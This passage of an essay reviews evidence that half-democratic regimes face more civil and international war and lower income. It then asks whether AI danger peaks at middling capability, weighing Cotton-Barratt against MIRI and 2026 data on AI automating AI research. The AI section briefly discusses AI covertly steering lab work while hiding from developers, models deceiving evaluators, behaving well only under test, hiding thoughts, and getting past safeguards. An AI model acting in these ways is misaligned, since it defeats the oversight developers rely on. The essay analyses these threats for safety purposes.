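The additions leave the gap between the middle and democracy intact but remove most of the gap between the middle and autocracy. The squared term is still statistically significant, but Gleditsch and Ruggeri prefer a straight line, in which more democracy means less conflict, because it is simpler and fits almost as well. The line also scores modestly better on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra terms. They suggest that partial democracies are often run by weak autocrats who offer half-hearted reforms to save themselves, in which case the weakness would explain both the reforms and the war.

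Gleditsch and Ruggeri may have flagged the wrong countries for violent participation, however. They treat a 1 on Polity's rating of competition as "factional", while Marshall and Cole list 1 as "repressed" and 3 as "factional". Gleditsch and Ruggeri also report that every country with a 1 had restricted participation, which sounds more like repression. If so, their flag picked out repressive governments, and its association with less conflict is unsurprising. This matters little for their results on irregular leaders, but it makes their straight-line relationship a less convincing answer to Vreeland's objection.

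### When the war comes first

Even if nothing else causes both half-democracy and war, war could cause half-democracy. A government facing a rebellion may censor the press, dismiss judges and suspend the constitution, which moves a democracy towards the middle of the scale.

Benmelech and Monteiro (2026), in *War and Democratic Backsliding*, estimated the size of this effect from 135 conflicts since 1948, 78 percent of which were within states. They compared each country that entered a conflict with countries that stayed at peace over the same years, allowing for regional trends and permanent differences between countries. The countries in conflict scored about 3 percent lower than the peaceful ones on V-Dem's measures of democracy when the conflict began, and 13 percent lower ten years later. The gap kept growing for eight years, although the median conflict lasted only three.

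Ten years after a country's first conflict began, its democracy score was about 30 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, so a country that would have scored 0.70 out of 1 would score about 0.49. Later conflicts and wars between states had no clear effect. Countries that were already autocracies showed no meaningful decline. In the year a conflict began, the chance that a country suspended its constitution rose by 16 percentage points, from a usual level of about 5 percent.

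Researchers usually leave out years when a war is already under way and use democracy scores from the year before a war starts. These precautions don't fully solve the problem, because the damage outlasts the war. A country can come out of a three-year war with a middling democracy score and then fall back into war. The second war will be counted as evidence that hybrid regimes are prone to civil war, although the first war may have made the country both less democratic and more likely to fight again. Gleditsch and Ruggeri estimate that a country's odds of a new conflict are nearly eight times as high just after a conflict as after a very long peace.

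Controlling for the time since the last conflict, as they and Krishnarajan and colleagues did, removes part of this distortion. How much remains is unclear. Benmelech and Monteiro's main sample excludes countries that entered another conflict within ten years, so it provides little evidence about countries that relapsed. They found no sign that democracy was declining before conflicts began. If anything, it was improving slightly faster than in the peaceful countries. That counts against the idea that governments typically become intermediate regimes because they expect a war.

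Benmelech and Monteiro also report that a country's level of democracy one to five years earlier does not predict whether it will be in conflict. This isn't evidence against the inverted U, because they tested only for a straight-line relationship, and the best straight line through a symmetrical hill is flat. In Gleditsch and Ruggeri's first model, for example, a straight line showed no significant effect of democracy, although the same data showed a clear curve.

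### Assuming the shape in advance

Assuming a curve can be just as misleading. Suppose the yearly risk of war is 4 percent at every Polity score from −10 to +5, and 1 percent for democracies, which score +6 or higher. The middle of the scale is then no more dangerous than full autocracy. But if countries are spread evenly along the scale and a researcher fits a curve with a squared term, the best fit peaks at about −4, with a risk of 4.3 percent there and 3.6 percent in a full autocracy. Bending the curve to fit the lower risk among democracies also creates a small dip at the autocratic end that is not in the data.

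Jones and Lupu (2018), in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, tried to avoid this problem. More than 100 studies had already asked whether civil war, terrorism or repression is more common in regimes between autocracy and democracy, without reaching a clear answer. Jones and Lupu blamed the practice of assuming a particular shape for the relationship and choosing arbitrary limits for "the middle".

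They used a large collection of decision trees instead. A tree divides the data at the point that best separates violent cases from peaceful ones, for example countries above and below a certain democracy score. It then divides each group again, perhaps by income or population, and uses the average outcome in each final group as its prediction. Averaging many trees, each grown from a somewhat different sample, makes the prediction less sensitive to chance patterns in the data. The estimated relationship between democracy and violence can be a hill, a slope, a sudden step or a flat line, and its shape can differ between kinds of country.

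Support for a dangerous middle was most consistent for minor civil conflict, which usually means fewer than 1,000 battle deaths in a year. There was no support for the idea that repression is worst in the middle. The result for minor conflict agrees with the V-Dem re-test, which counted conflicts with as few as 25 deaths. Much of the later evidence is therefore about armed conflicts that most people would hesitate to call civil wars, so it would be a mistake to use it to support claims about the largest civil wars.

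Even a well-measured relationship may not last. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested Goldstone and colleagues' forecasting model in different periods and found that its accuracy varied a good deal. It was highest from 1995 to 2004, the period in which the original researchers had tested it, and relatively poor more recently. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings alone did not account for the decline, even though they broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as fairly safe.

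They conclude that the causes of instability change over time, and they warn against treating a successful forecast as proof of a theory. They found similar problems with models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict. The early estimates of how much more dangerous hybrid regimes are should therefore be read as averages for particular decades, and applying them unchanged to a country today would be unwise.

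### The version that still stands

The broadest recent assessment is a systematic review by Basedau (2026), which covers 66 large cross-national studies and concentrates on the past decade. Basedau concludes that democracy has a modest pacifying effect. Durable liberal democracies tend to be peaceful, and hybrid regimes are more prone to conflict. But the relationship depends on the type of democracy, the type of conflict and other variables. This conclusion is more favourable to democracy than the conventional view that democracy does little to prevent conflict within states.

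The best-supported finding is that hybrid regimes have more armed conflict than durable liberal democracies, especially small conflicts. The evidence that they have more than full autocracies is weaker. That difference is clearest when hybrid regimes are identified by partial freedom to speak and organise, and it shrinks or disappears with other measures of democracy. An inverted U, with conflict highest in hybrid regimes, depends equally on both comparisons.

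Researchers also haven't established that half-democratic institutions themselves cause the extra risk of civil war. Weak states, insecure leaders and earlier wars probably explain a good part of it, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects from those of the institutions. The largest early figures, such as the 28-fold odds for factional partial democracies, are a poor guide to the danger of being half-democratic, because that category was partly defined by violence.

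## Is the danger in being halfway or in changing?

A new hybrid regime is halfway between autocracy and democracy, and its institutions have also recently changed. If the recent change raises the risk of war, the danger fades as the new institutions settle, even if the country stays halfway permanently. But if the risk comes from being halfway, it lasts as long as the regime stays hybrid, and the country would do better to move quickly to either autocracy or democracy, whichever it can reach.

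Ideally, researchers would compare old hybrid regimes with new ones and also study countries that changed a great deal without stopping halfway, but there are hardly any such countries. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) counts 433 regime changes in about 170 countries between 1960 and 2024. Only seven went straight from autocracy to democracy, and none went straight from democracy to autocracy. The rest took a country into or out of a hybrid regime.

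### New hybrid regimes and civil war

In *Changing lanes or stuck in the middle*, Regan and Bell (2010) found that hybrid regimes are most likely to fall into civil war in their first few years. The risk was higher for those that had previously been democracies, and it increased with the size of the change.

A danger that is greatest in the first years may be an effect of change, but the same pattern can appear because the most fragile regimes fall into war first. Suppose half of all new hybrid regimes have a 10 percent risk of civil war every year, the other half have a 1 percent risk, and neither risk ever changes. The average risk is 5.5 percent in the first year. By the eleventh year, war has removed about two-thirds of the fragile regimes, and the average among those still at peace is about 3.5 percent, although no country has become safer. Epstein, Bates and colleagues (2006) had to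 correct for this effect in *Democratic Transitions* when they estimated how long democracies survive.

The link with the size of the move is harder to explain this way, so Regan and Bell's results favour change as a cause. The measurement problems in Polity are still a worry, since early violence could show up in the scores as a large fall just before a war.

By Hegre and colleagues' figures, a regime change adds as much risk as 2.6 further years as a hybrid. Campos and colleagues estimate that hybrid regimes last 14.9 years on average. Over that time, the change would account for only about a fifth of the extra risk compared with a democracy, and the rest would come from staying a hybrid. The change's true share is larger if Regan and Bell are right about the first few years, but nobody has settled by how much.

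### From mass politics to war between states

The best-known argument that change is dangerous concerns wars with other countries. *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War* (Mansfield and Snyder, 2002) starts from Huntington's point that people can enter politics faster than institutions make room for them. When this happens in an autocracy that is opening up, leaders suddenly need popular support and have few routine ways to win it.

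Nationalism is an easy substitute. It works especially well for groups that could lose from democracy, such as army officers, landowners and businesses that profit from empire. By appealing to the nation, they can claim to rule in the people's name without letting voters remove them. They can also call their opponents traitors working with a foreign enemy, and voters have trouble checking such claims when a few interests control much of the press.

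These elites then find it hard to stop. Mansfield and Snyder's main example is Germany before the First World War, where landowners supported the battle fleet that industrialists wanted, and the industrialists supported high tariffs on grain in return. The deal gave each group what it cared about most, but it drew Germany into a naval race and a trade quarrel. Rivals could also take a more nationalist line than the government. The Navy League, a middle-class nationalist group, argued that if enemies encircled Germany, as its rulers claimed, those rulers were failing to defend it. Partly to answer such critics, the government provoked crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, which left Germany more isolated.

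A divided government is also hard to bargain with. One faction may offer a compromise while another prepares to attack, so other countries can't rely on its promises or its threats. In July 1914 the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister asked whether the chancellor or the head of the army ruled in Berlin.

Chile followed a similar course on a smaller scale. In 1874 it gave the vote to all male property owners, and parties began to compete for a larger electorate. Five years later, during a severe economic slump, Bolivia sharply raised taxes on Chilean nitrate companies in the Atacama Desert. Mining interests planted pro-war stories in the newspapers. Congressional elections were approaching, and the opposition was already attacking President Aníbal Pinto as weak for avoiding a war with Argentina. Pinto had hoped to avoid this war too, but he declared it because he would otherwise have lost office.

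In a mature democracy, by contrast, the people a reckless war would hurt have better information about it and can vote out the politicians responsible. Mansfield and Snyder therefore expect the danger to be greatest when a country leaves autocracy and stops halfway, and to fall quickly once it becomes a full democracy.

### Measuring the effect

Mansfield and Snyder tested the argument on the world's independent states from 1816 to 1992, using about 9,200 country-years. For each country-year, they checked whether the country entered a war with a foreign opponent, including colonial wars, and compared its regime one year earlier with its regime six years earlier. A move from autocracy to a hybrid regime in those five years counted as an incomplete democratic transition, and a move to full democracy counted as a complete one. They controlled for whether the country was a major power, whether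 it was in a civil war, and how evenly strength was spread among the major powers.

They also measured institutional strength, using an index from 0 to 10 of how concentrated authority was in the central government. The average score was 5.6, and Chile scored 3 at the time of its war. The table gives the estimated chance of entering a war in a given year for a country that is not a major power and has no civil war.

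| Concentration of authority | After an incomplete democratic transition | After a complete democratic transition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.3% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The coefficients imply that a similar country with no regime change has about a 2.4 percent chance of war at every level of concentration. An incomplete transition therefore makes war almost five times as likely in the least centralised countries in the table, but doesn't raise the risk once the concentration index passes about 5.2. The average score is higher than that, so the model doesn't predict that an incomplete transition makes war more likely in a country with typical institutions.

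Being a hybrid regime did not in itself seem to raise the risk of war. In five versions of this test, using different measures of regime type, Mansfield and Snyder compared countries that were hybrid at both the start and the end of the five years with stable democracies. In four versions, there was no clear difference in the odds of war between the two groups. In the fifth, which classified regimes by the limits on the chief executive, the stable hybrids had about 38 percent lower odds of war. Movement towards autocracy also had little effect on war, whereas Regan and Bell found that falls from democracy were especially likely to lead to civil war. So if change is dangerous, the dangerous direction may depend on the kind of war.

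When Mansfield and Snyder looked only at which countries started wars, a complete transition had an effect for only a year or two. Turkey, for example, restored elections in 1973 and invaded Cyprus in 1974. Incomplete transitions had a clear effect only when the researchers measured change over seven to ten years. They attribute the delay to the time it takes to build nationalist coalitions. But a country with an incomplete transition in the ten-year measure was an autocracy about eleven years before the year being studied and a hybrid regime one year before it, so it may have been halfway for most of a decade. Over so long a period, there is little difference between having changed and being halfway.

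The claim about weak institutions has two further problems. The index rises when a leader faces *fewer* limits on power, so it measures centralisation at least as much as the strength of courts or parliaments. That makes it poor support for the advice to build such institutions before holding elections. And in the results on who started wars, the index made no difference to the effect of democratisation, although in the theory weak institutions turn nationalism into aggression.

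### The wars behind the statistics

War is rare, and so are incomplete transitions in countries with weak central authority, so a small number of cases can produce a large coefficient. In *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?*, Narang and Nelson (2009) found very few cases in which a country undergoing such a transition took part in a war. They concluded that the statistical relationship depends entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War.

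That result is damaging because the wars of the Ottoman break-up had a common cause, the empire's collapse, and several neighbours joined in. A model that records each country's entry into a war separately counts one regional crisis several times. Mansfield and Snyder had checked that their findings held without the years of the two world wars and the Korean War, but that check still included the fighting over Ottoman territory before 1914, including the Balkan Wars. They cite Serbia before those wars as an example of a half-finished transition.

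In their reply, *Pathways to War in Democratic Transitions* (2009), Mansfield and Snyder stood by their argument and applied it to civil war as well as international war. They argued that growing mass participation and weak institutions together give both rising and declining elites the motive and the opportunity to use nationalism. This may well explain what happened in Germany and Chile, and Narang and Nelson's result doesn't refute it. But war followed in those cases. To know how dangerous half-finished transitions usually are, we also need to count the ones that ended peacefully, and the evidence for that count is the weakest. The 11.3 percent in the table should not be applied to any other setting.

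### The economic cost of staying

The strongest recent evidence that being halfway does lasting harm is about income, not violence. Campos and colleagues compared GDP per person in autocracies, democracies and hybrid regimes, which they identified using Polity, V-Dem and Freedom House ratings. They found that hybrid regimes end up roughly 20 percent poorer than either autocracies or democracies.

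One proposed explanation is that several powerful groups in a hybrid regime compete to extract wealth from the economy. An autocrat who expects to stay in power has some interest in the country's total output because he takes a share of it, and democratic politicians have to answer to a majority. Neither restraint works well in a hybrid regime. Formal rules also tend to differ from what officials do, so investors have less reason to trust the government's promises.

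The estimate builds up from small yearly differences. In the authors' preferred model, which allows for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year, an autocracy gains about 0.5 percent a year on a hybrid regime and a democracy gains about 0.66 percent. Because 97.3 percent of any gain carries over into later income, the long-run gaps are much larger:

- autocracy over hybrid regime: 0.495 / (1 − 0.973) ≈ 18 percent
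- democracy over hybrid regime: 0.657 / (1 − 0.973) ≈ 24 percent

(The article's text assigns these two figures to the wrong regimes, but its table has them in this order.) The figures apply only if the difference in regime is permanent. Over 15 years, which is about how long a hybrid regime lasts on average, the same equation gives gaps of roughly 9 and 12 percent.

Campos and colleagues then tested whether the loss was only a temporary cost of changing regime. When they added a variable for the year of a change and the year after, income was about 1.2 percent lower in those years, so change does have a cost. But the disadvantage of being a hybrid regime grew very slightly. The article also describes a test that drops the transition years, but the reported results still include the transition variable, which would be impossible if those years were gone.

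A two-year variable can't rule out a transition that does damage for longer than two years. Better evidence comes from comparing countries that kept one regime for at least five years before a change and another for at least five years after it. Countries that became hybrid regimes fell further behind the longer they stayed hybrid, whereas temporary harm from the change should level off or reverse.

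As with armed conflict, the comparison with autocracy is the less certain of the two. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 18 percent gap runs from about zero to 36 percent, and the gap drops to 8 percent and is no longer statistically significant with a different estimation method. Autocracies may also exaggerate their growth, but the pattern held when Campos and colleagues replaced GDP with the brightness of night-time lights in satellite data from the 1990s onwards.

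A lasting loss of income is not evidence of a lasting risk of war. Poverty may make a country more prone to civil war, in which case staying halfway would add to the danger indirectly, but Campos and colleagues did not test this.

### How countries leave the middle

Campos and colleagues describe hybrid regimes as a durable equilibrium, meaning that they tend to sustain themselves. Their average life of 14.9 years partly supports this, since autocracies in the same data last only about 17 years and democracies about 23. But Campos and colleagues also call hybrid regimes the least stable of the three types.

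Epstein and colleagues show more clearly how the period ends. They followed 169 countries from 1960 to 2000 and used a narrower and more democratic middle category, "partial democracy", which covered Polity scores from +1 to +7. In 2002 it included Ethiopia at the lower end and Russia at the upper end.

| Regime | Share leaving the category each year |
|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.7% |
| Partial democracy | 9.6% |
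| Full democracy | 1.8% |

If 9.6 percent of partial democracies leave that category every year, half are gone within about seven years. Almost 40 percent were in a different category five years later, which is what a constant rate would produce. Only eight countries were partial democracies for their entire time in the data, and all were new states no more than 11 years old.

Of the 74 exits from partial democracy, 49 were to autocracy and 25 to full democracy. That is close to two to one, although Campos and colleagues cite this study as showing that the two outcomes are about equally likely. Epstein and colleagues could not say much about which way a given country would go. Higher income made partial democracies somewhat less likely to fall back into autocracy, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once the model included trade, natural resources and past instability.

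How long a country stays between autocracy and democracy also depends on how researchers define those categories. Walter gives Singapore as the example of the longest-running anocracy, but Epstein and colleagues classify it as a partial democracy that became an autocracy.

The two dangers can't be completely separated, because being halfway makes further change more likely. Moves into or out of partial democracy made up 80 percent of all the changes that Epstein and colleagues recorded. A country that gets through the risky first years of a hybrid regime may therefore soon change again and enter a new period of risk. Argentina, Brazil and Sudan each changed regime ten times between 1960 and 2024, by Campos and colleagues' count. For countries like these, the danger of changing keeps returning for about as long as they remain halfway.

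Countries that pass through the intermediate stage once and quickly seem to do much better. Mansfield and Snyder found that transitions that soon reached full democracy added little risk of war, except in the first year or two. Campos and colleagues found that countries leaving autocracy gained economically if they became full democracies within five years, while those that stalled did worse. But neither result shows that speed itself helps, because countries that finish the transition in five years probably had better courts, richer economies or less bitter divisions at the start. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that sorting countries by how their transitions turned out may bias the comparison. A country without those advantages could move just as fast and still end up among the two-thirds that go back.

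## Is AI hardest to keep safe at middling levels of capability?

There is no record of AI catastrophes to count, as there is of civil wars in half-democratic states, so the case that AI is most dangerous at middling capability has to rest on argument. Cotton-Barratt (2024) gave the clearest early version in *AI safety tax dynamics*. He expects the most dangerous period to come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond human ability, above all in research and strategic planning.

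Cotton-Barratt argues that roughly human-level AI lacks the means to cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks earlier systems will have done much of the work of making strongly superintelligent AI safe by the time it arrives. He isn't very confident in this view and offered it partly to start a discussion.

### The safety tax

The safety tax is the extra effort needed to make a system safe. It depends on how powerful the system is and how confident people want to be that nothing will go wrong. Cotton-Barratt is concerned with existential catastrophe, so a system that often misbehaves but couldn't do irreparable harm has a low tax in his sense.

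A high tax is dangerous only if developers don't do the safety work it requires. Whether they do depends on how much they can invest in safety and in capabilities, and on whether rivals can agree to hold capabilities back until safety catches up. AI can affect these factors much more than most technologies can. It can do research on both capabilities and safety, and may help people coordinate, whereas better solar panels don't help anyone do research or negotiate treaties. Each generation of AI therefore changes how hard the next one is to keep safe.

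Suppose a company needs one unit of safety work for every nine units of capabilities work, and spends 10 percent of its budget on safety. AI then makes each dollar ten times as productive in capabilities research but only twice as productive in safety research. If the company splits its budget the same way, it now gets 45 units of capabilities work for every unit of safety work. To return to nine to one, it would have to spend about 36 percent of its budget on safety. If the productivity gains were reversed, about 2 percent would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they show that automation can raise or lower the share of the budget that safety needs even if the systems themselves are no harder or easier to make safe.

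### Why human-level AI might be too weak

Cotton-Barratt considers several ways roughly human-level AI might cause an existential catastrophe. It could try to build its own power, perhaps through organised crime, but it would have to compete with criminals who also used AI. It could try to set up its own leading AI laboratory, but it would need enormous computing power and a large organisation, and would have to keep both secret.

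The AI could also stay inside an existing laboratory and steer the work there. Cotton-Barratt thinks this would be hard because the laboratory would be looking for such behaviour and could switch the system off. The AI would need to hide what it was doing from its developers the whole time.

This last possibility looks less remote than it did in 2024. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report from September. Anthropic says it screens every action before the agents carry it out. But Cotton-Barratt's argument assumes that laboratories can see what their systems are doing, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

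The judgment that current systems are too weak for catastrophe has held up so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

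Cotton-Barratt's argument is mainly about AI that acts against people's wishes. It is much less reassuring about AI that does what a malicious person wants, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Such misuse could be dangerous at a lower level of capability.

### Why strong superintelligence might be easier

Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to be low once the technology matures, because he thinks it must be possible to build a mind that does a lot of useful thinking safely. The first such minds may need heavy oversight. As researchers learn which kinds of thinking are safe and what triggers the unsafe kinds, they should be able to build systems that need less oversight.

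Cotton-Barratt also expects moderately superintelligent systems to work out much of the theory before stronger ones exist. Researchers today have to develop basic theory while still finding out how real systems behave. Later researchers, human or artificial, would start with the theory and only need to learn the peculiarities of each new system. They would also have practical experience, because moderately superintelligent systems would already be dangerous enough to force people to learn to align them (make them reliably pursue the aims people intend). A new type of AI could make many of these methods obsolete, but he thinks some general practices would survive.

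Knowledge about safety lowers the tax, and greater capability helps only if people use it to gain that knowledge. If a company used its moderately superintelligent systems only to build stronger ones, there would be no reason to expect the tax to fall. Even a low tax would mean only that developers can control their systems, not that a world with mature AI would be safe for society as a whole.

### Automating capabilities research first

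Capabilities research may also get furthest ahead of safety research at middling levels of capability. Before superintelligence, people automate each field at roughly human speed, so no field can get very far ahead. Strong superintelligence can probably automate every kind of research well, and progress in each field then depends mainly on how much computing power people give it. In between, AI may be superhuman in some fields and still mediocre in others.

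By itself, this would make safety research as likely to get ahead of capabilities research as to fall behind it. Cotton-Barratt replies that the period would still be risky, because safety research might fall behind. He also gives two reasons to think capabilities research will usually be automated first.

One is that capabilities are easier to measure than safety. A researcher who wants a model to write better code can run the code and count how many programs work, and an AI can try thousands of changes and keep those that raise the score. Safety has fewer good scores. A model that behaves well on every test may be safe, or it may behave well only when it is being tested. Cotton-Barratt suspects that capability research will lose this advantage as AI gets stronger, because stronger AI could judge results without simple scores or design better scores.

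The other reason is that safety research may need what he calls philosophical competence, the ability to recognise which directions are safer when no experiment can show this. Capabilities research seems to need less of it. He expects systems to have this competence "in some sense" by the time they approach strong superintelligence.

In comments on the post, Will Aldred doubted this. He thought that even a superintelligence trying to do what people wanted had only a 30 or 40 percent chance of being philosophically competent by default, meaning that it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. Part of his evidence was that OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, had improved far more in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus, than in free-form writing. Philosophy has few clear right answers, so he expected AI to be especially bad at it in the years before superintelligence.

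Cotton-Barratt replied by distinguishing two kinds of competence. Strong competence covers all philosophical questions, including what makes anything right or wrong, and he did not claim that AI would have it. Weak competence covers questions that have factual answers but can't be tested, where clear thinking still leads to better predictions. One such question is whether a proposed AI would do something that well-informed people would consider terrible. He expects developers to want weak competence because it would be useful for many tasks. They could train for it by setting puzzles in artificial worlds where they know the answers and the AI has to reason its way to them.

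This answers part of Aldred's objection, but success in artificial worlds doesn't guarantee success on the real questions, whose answers nobody can check. Aldred also pointed out that an AI could be excellent at particle physics and the science of consciousness, both of which seem to fit the definition, and still fail to notice that an action was terrible. Cotton-Barratt accepted that training in one field might not generalise. He thought that skill in several such fields, without training in any of them, would be good evidence of the general ability. Much of the expected fall in the tax depends on AI gaining this ability soon enough, and nobody has shown that it will.

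### The view that danger keeps rising

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on AI alignment for two decades, doesn't think the danger will fall if AI development continues on its current path. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI won't stay near human level for long, and that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively.

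MIRI argues for a quick passage through the middling levels of capability, partly on the basis of hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. AI can also help to improve AI. MIRI cites the board game Go as a precedent. Within about a year, AI went from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the best.

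Go is an unusually favourable example. Chess programs were entering human tournaments in 1967, but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. General-purpose AI is progressing at a speed somewhere between the two. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes data from METR in which the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubled every seven months at first and then about every four. In March 2024, a leading model could manage tasks that take a person about four minutes. Doubling every four months makes the tasks eight times as long each year, but getting from minutes of work to months of it still takes years.

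MIRI's other main argument is that experience with weak systems may not help with strong ones. It says many problems of aligning a superintelligence don't appear while AI is too weak to be dangerous. You can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you're watching. Likewise, an AI with no real chance of taking over is in a different situation from one with a real chance, and developers can't safely test the second situation. MIRI also thinks that training models to avoid suspicious thoughts may only teach them to hide those thoughts.

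MIRI and Cotton-Barratt agree more than they seem to. MIRI thinks safe superintelligence is probably possible in principle, but that working out how to build it could take several generations of researchers. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to do much of that research as it becomes more capable. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can learn enough before the systems become lethal.

They could even agree about when a catastrophe would be most likely to begin. Suppose the danger rises at every level of capability, with these invented figures:

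| Level of AI | Chance of catastrophe if the world gets there | Chance that catastrophe begins at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level | 1% | 1% |
| Mild superintelligence | 30% | 30% |
| Moderate superintelligence | 60% | 42% |
| Strong superintelligence | 90% | 25% |

Strong superintelligence is more dangerous than moderate superintelligence, but the catastrophe is most likely to begin at the moderate level because fewer than three worlds in ten survive long enough to reach the strong one. So a forecast that disaster will probably strike in the middle doesn't show that danger follows an inverted U. Cotton-Barratt thinks a world that gets through the middle is fairly safe afterwards, but in this table it still faces the most dangerous level.

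### What a few years of human-level AI would change

MIRI's case is weaker if roughly human-level AI exists for several years before much stronger AI. Developers could then use it to do alignment research, study how such systems go wrong, and give it sensitive jobs that they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. *Intermediate Superintelligence* adds that people might get "wake-up calls", cases of misbehaviour serious enough to provoke action but not to cause irreparable harm. It expects capabilities to rise gradually because AI research depends on expensive training runs as well as ideas, so even brilliant systems would spend much of their time waiting for results. But it warns that AI can go from incompetent to highly competent at a task in a single generation.

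How much this period helps depends on when AI systems start to work against their developers. If they start long before they could succeed, researchers can catch them, study them and test remedies. If they start only long after they surpass people at nearly everything, developers will already have had very capable, cooperative systems to help with the problem. The worst case is that AI becomes hostile at about the same time as it becomes able to succeed. Rapid progress makes this more likely, because AI can then move from one level of capability to a much higher one within months.

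MIRI cites experiments from 2024 in which models deceived their evaluators, though not very competently. These early cases give researchers something to study, but MIRI worries that their clumsiness leads observers to dismiss the problem too soon.

Even with plenty of practice, developers would eventually have to trust safeguards that nobody has fully tested against a system that could do irreparable harm if they failed. Suppose there are six safeguards, each with a two in three chance of still working at that point. If their failures are independent, the chance of success is about 9 percent when safety requires all six to work and above 99.8 percent when any one is enough. Real safeguards would fall somewhere between these extremes, and their failures wouldn't be independent, because an AI clever enough to get past one might well get past others. A period of human-level AI would improve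 the odds by giving developers time to add safeguards and find shared weaknesses.

### How much AI now speeds up capabilities research

In 2024, the automation of much of AI development by AI itself was mostly a forecast. By late 2026 there was good evidence that it was happening. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Here, "led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

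IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company gathered about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, broad and narrow. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The figure therefore depends on Claude's judgment of its own work. The exact percentage may be wrong, but rating errors could explain the whole rise since February only if they were very large and had grown a great deal over that period.

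*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation into whether AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

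Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the METR assessment as showing that the company has already crossed that threshold. That reading is reasonable but not certain, because the assessment's range starts at 1.1.

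Data from OpenAI also suggest faster progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen data after the first and largest stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found, across 13 models, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

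AI assistance may not be the reason for the sudden fall. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, and that a model from around March 2026 may have put two years of human research into use at once. If so, part of the fall came from catching up, and the rate should slow again.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Progress can therefore speed up without a change in loss.

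This evidence supports Cotton-Barratt's premise that AI will speed up capabilities research. It also gives some support to MIRI's expectation of a quick passage, since a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is fast. But neither the share of work that Claude leads nor the fall in the loss shows at what level of capability danger peaks.

### Whether safety research is keeping up

Cotton-Barratt's argument also depends on safety research falling behind at middling levels of capability, and there is much less evidence for that. Anthropic's figures, taken at face value, suggest the opposite. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, but for research that AI carried out, the share was 12 percent. This implies that AI-run research made up about twice as large a share of safety computing as of capabilities computing.

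Those shares are a rough guide to effort, and they understate the work on safety. Safety research often needs less computing power than training large models, and KSL notes that Anthropic classed work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. More importantly, the shares measure how much research AI is doing, not how good the results are.

Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at research judgment, which Cotton-Barratt expected to lag. In an Anthropic experiment that The Next Web describes, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But a researcher can usually find out within days whether a next step worked. Aldred was worried about something closer to whether a method will keep a much stronger system safe, which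 is a different kind of question.

Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence for faster progress also comes from tasks with clear answers. We would expect this pattern if AI speeds up measurable work most, but also if evaluators can only detect progress where they can measure it, so we can't tell from the pattern which explanation is right.

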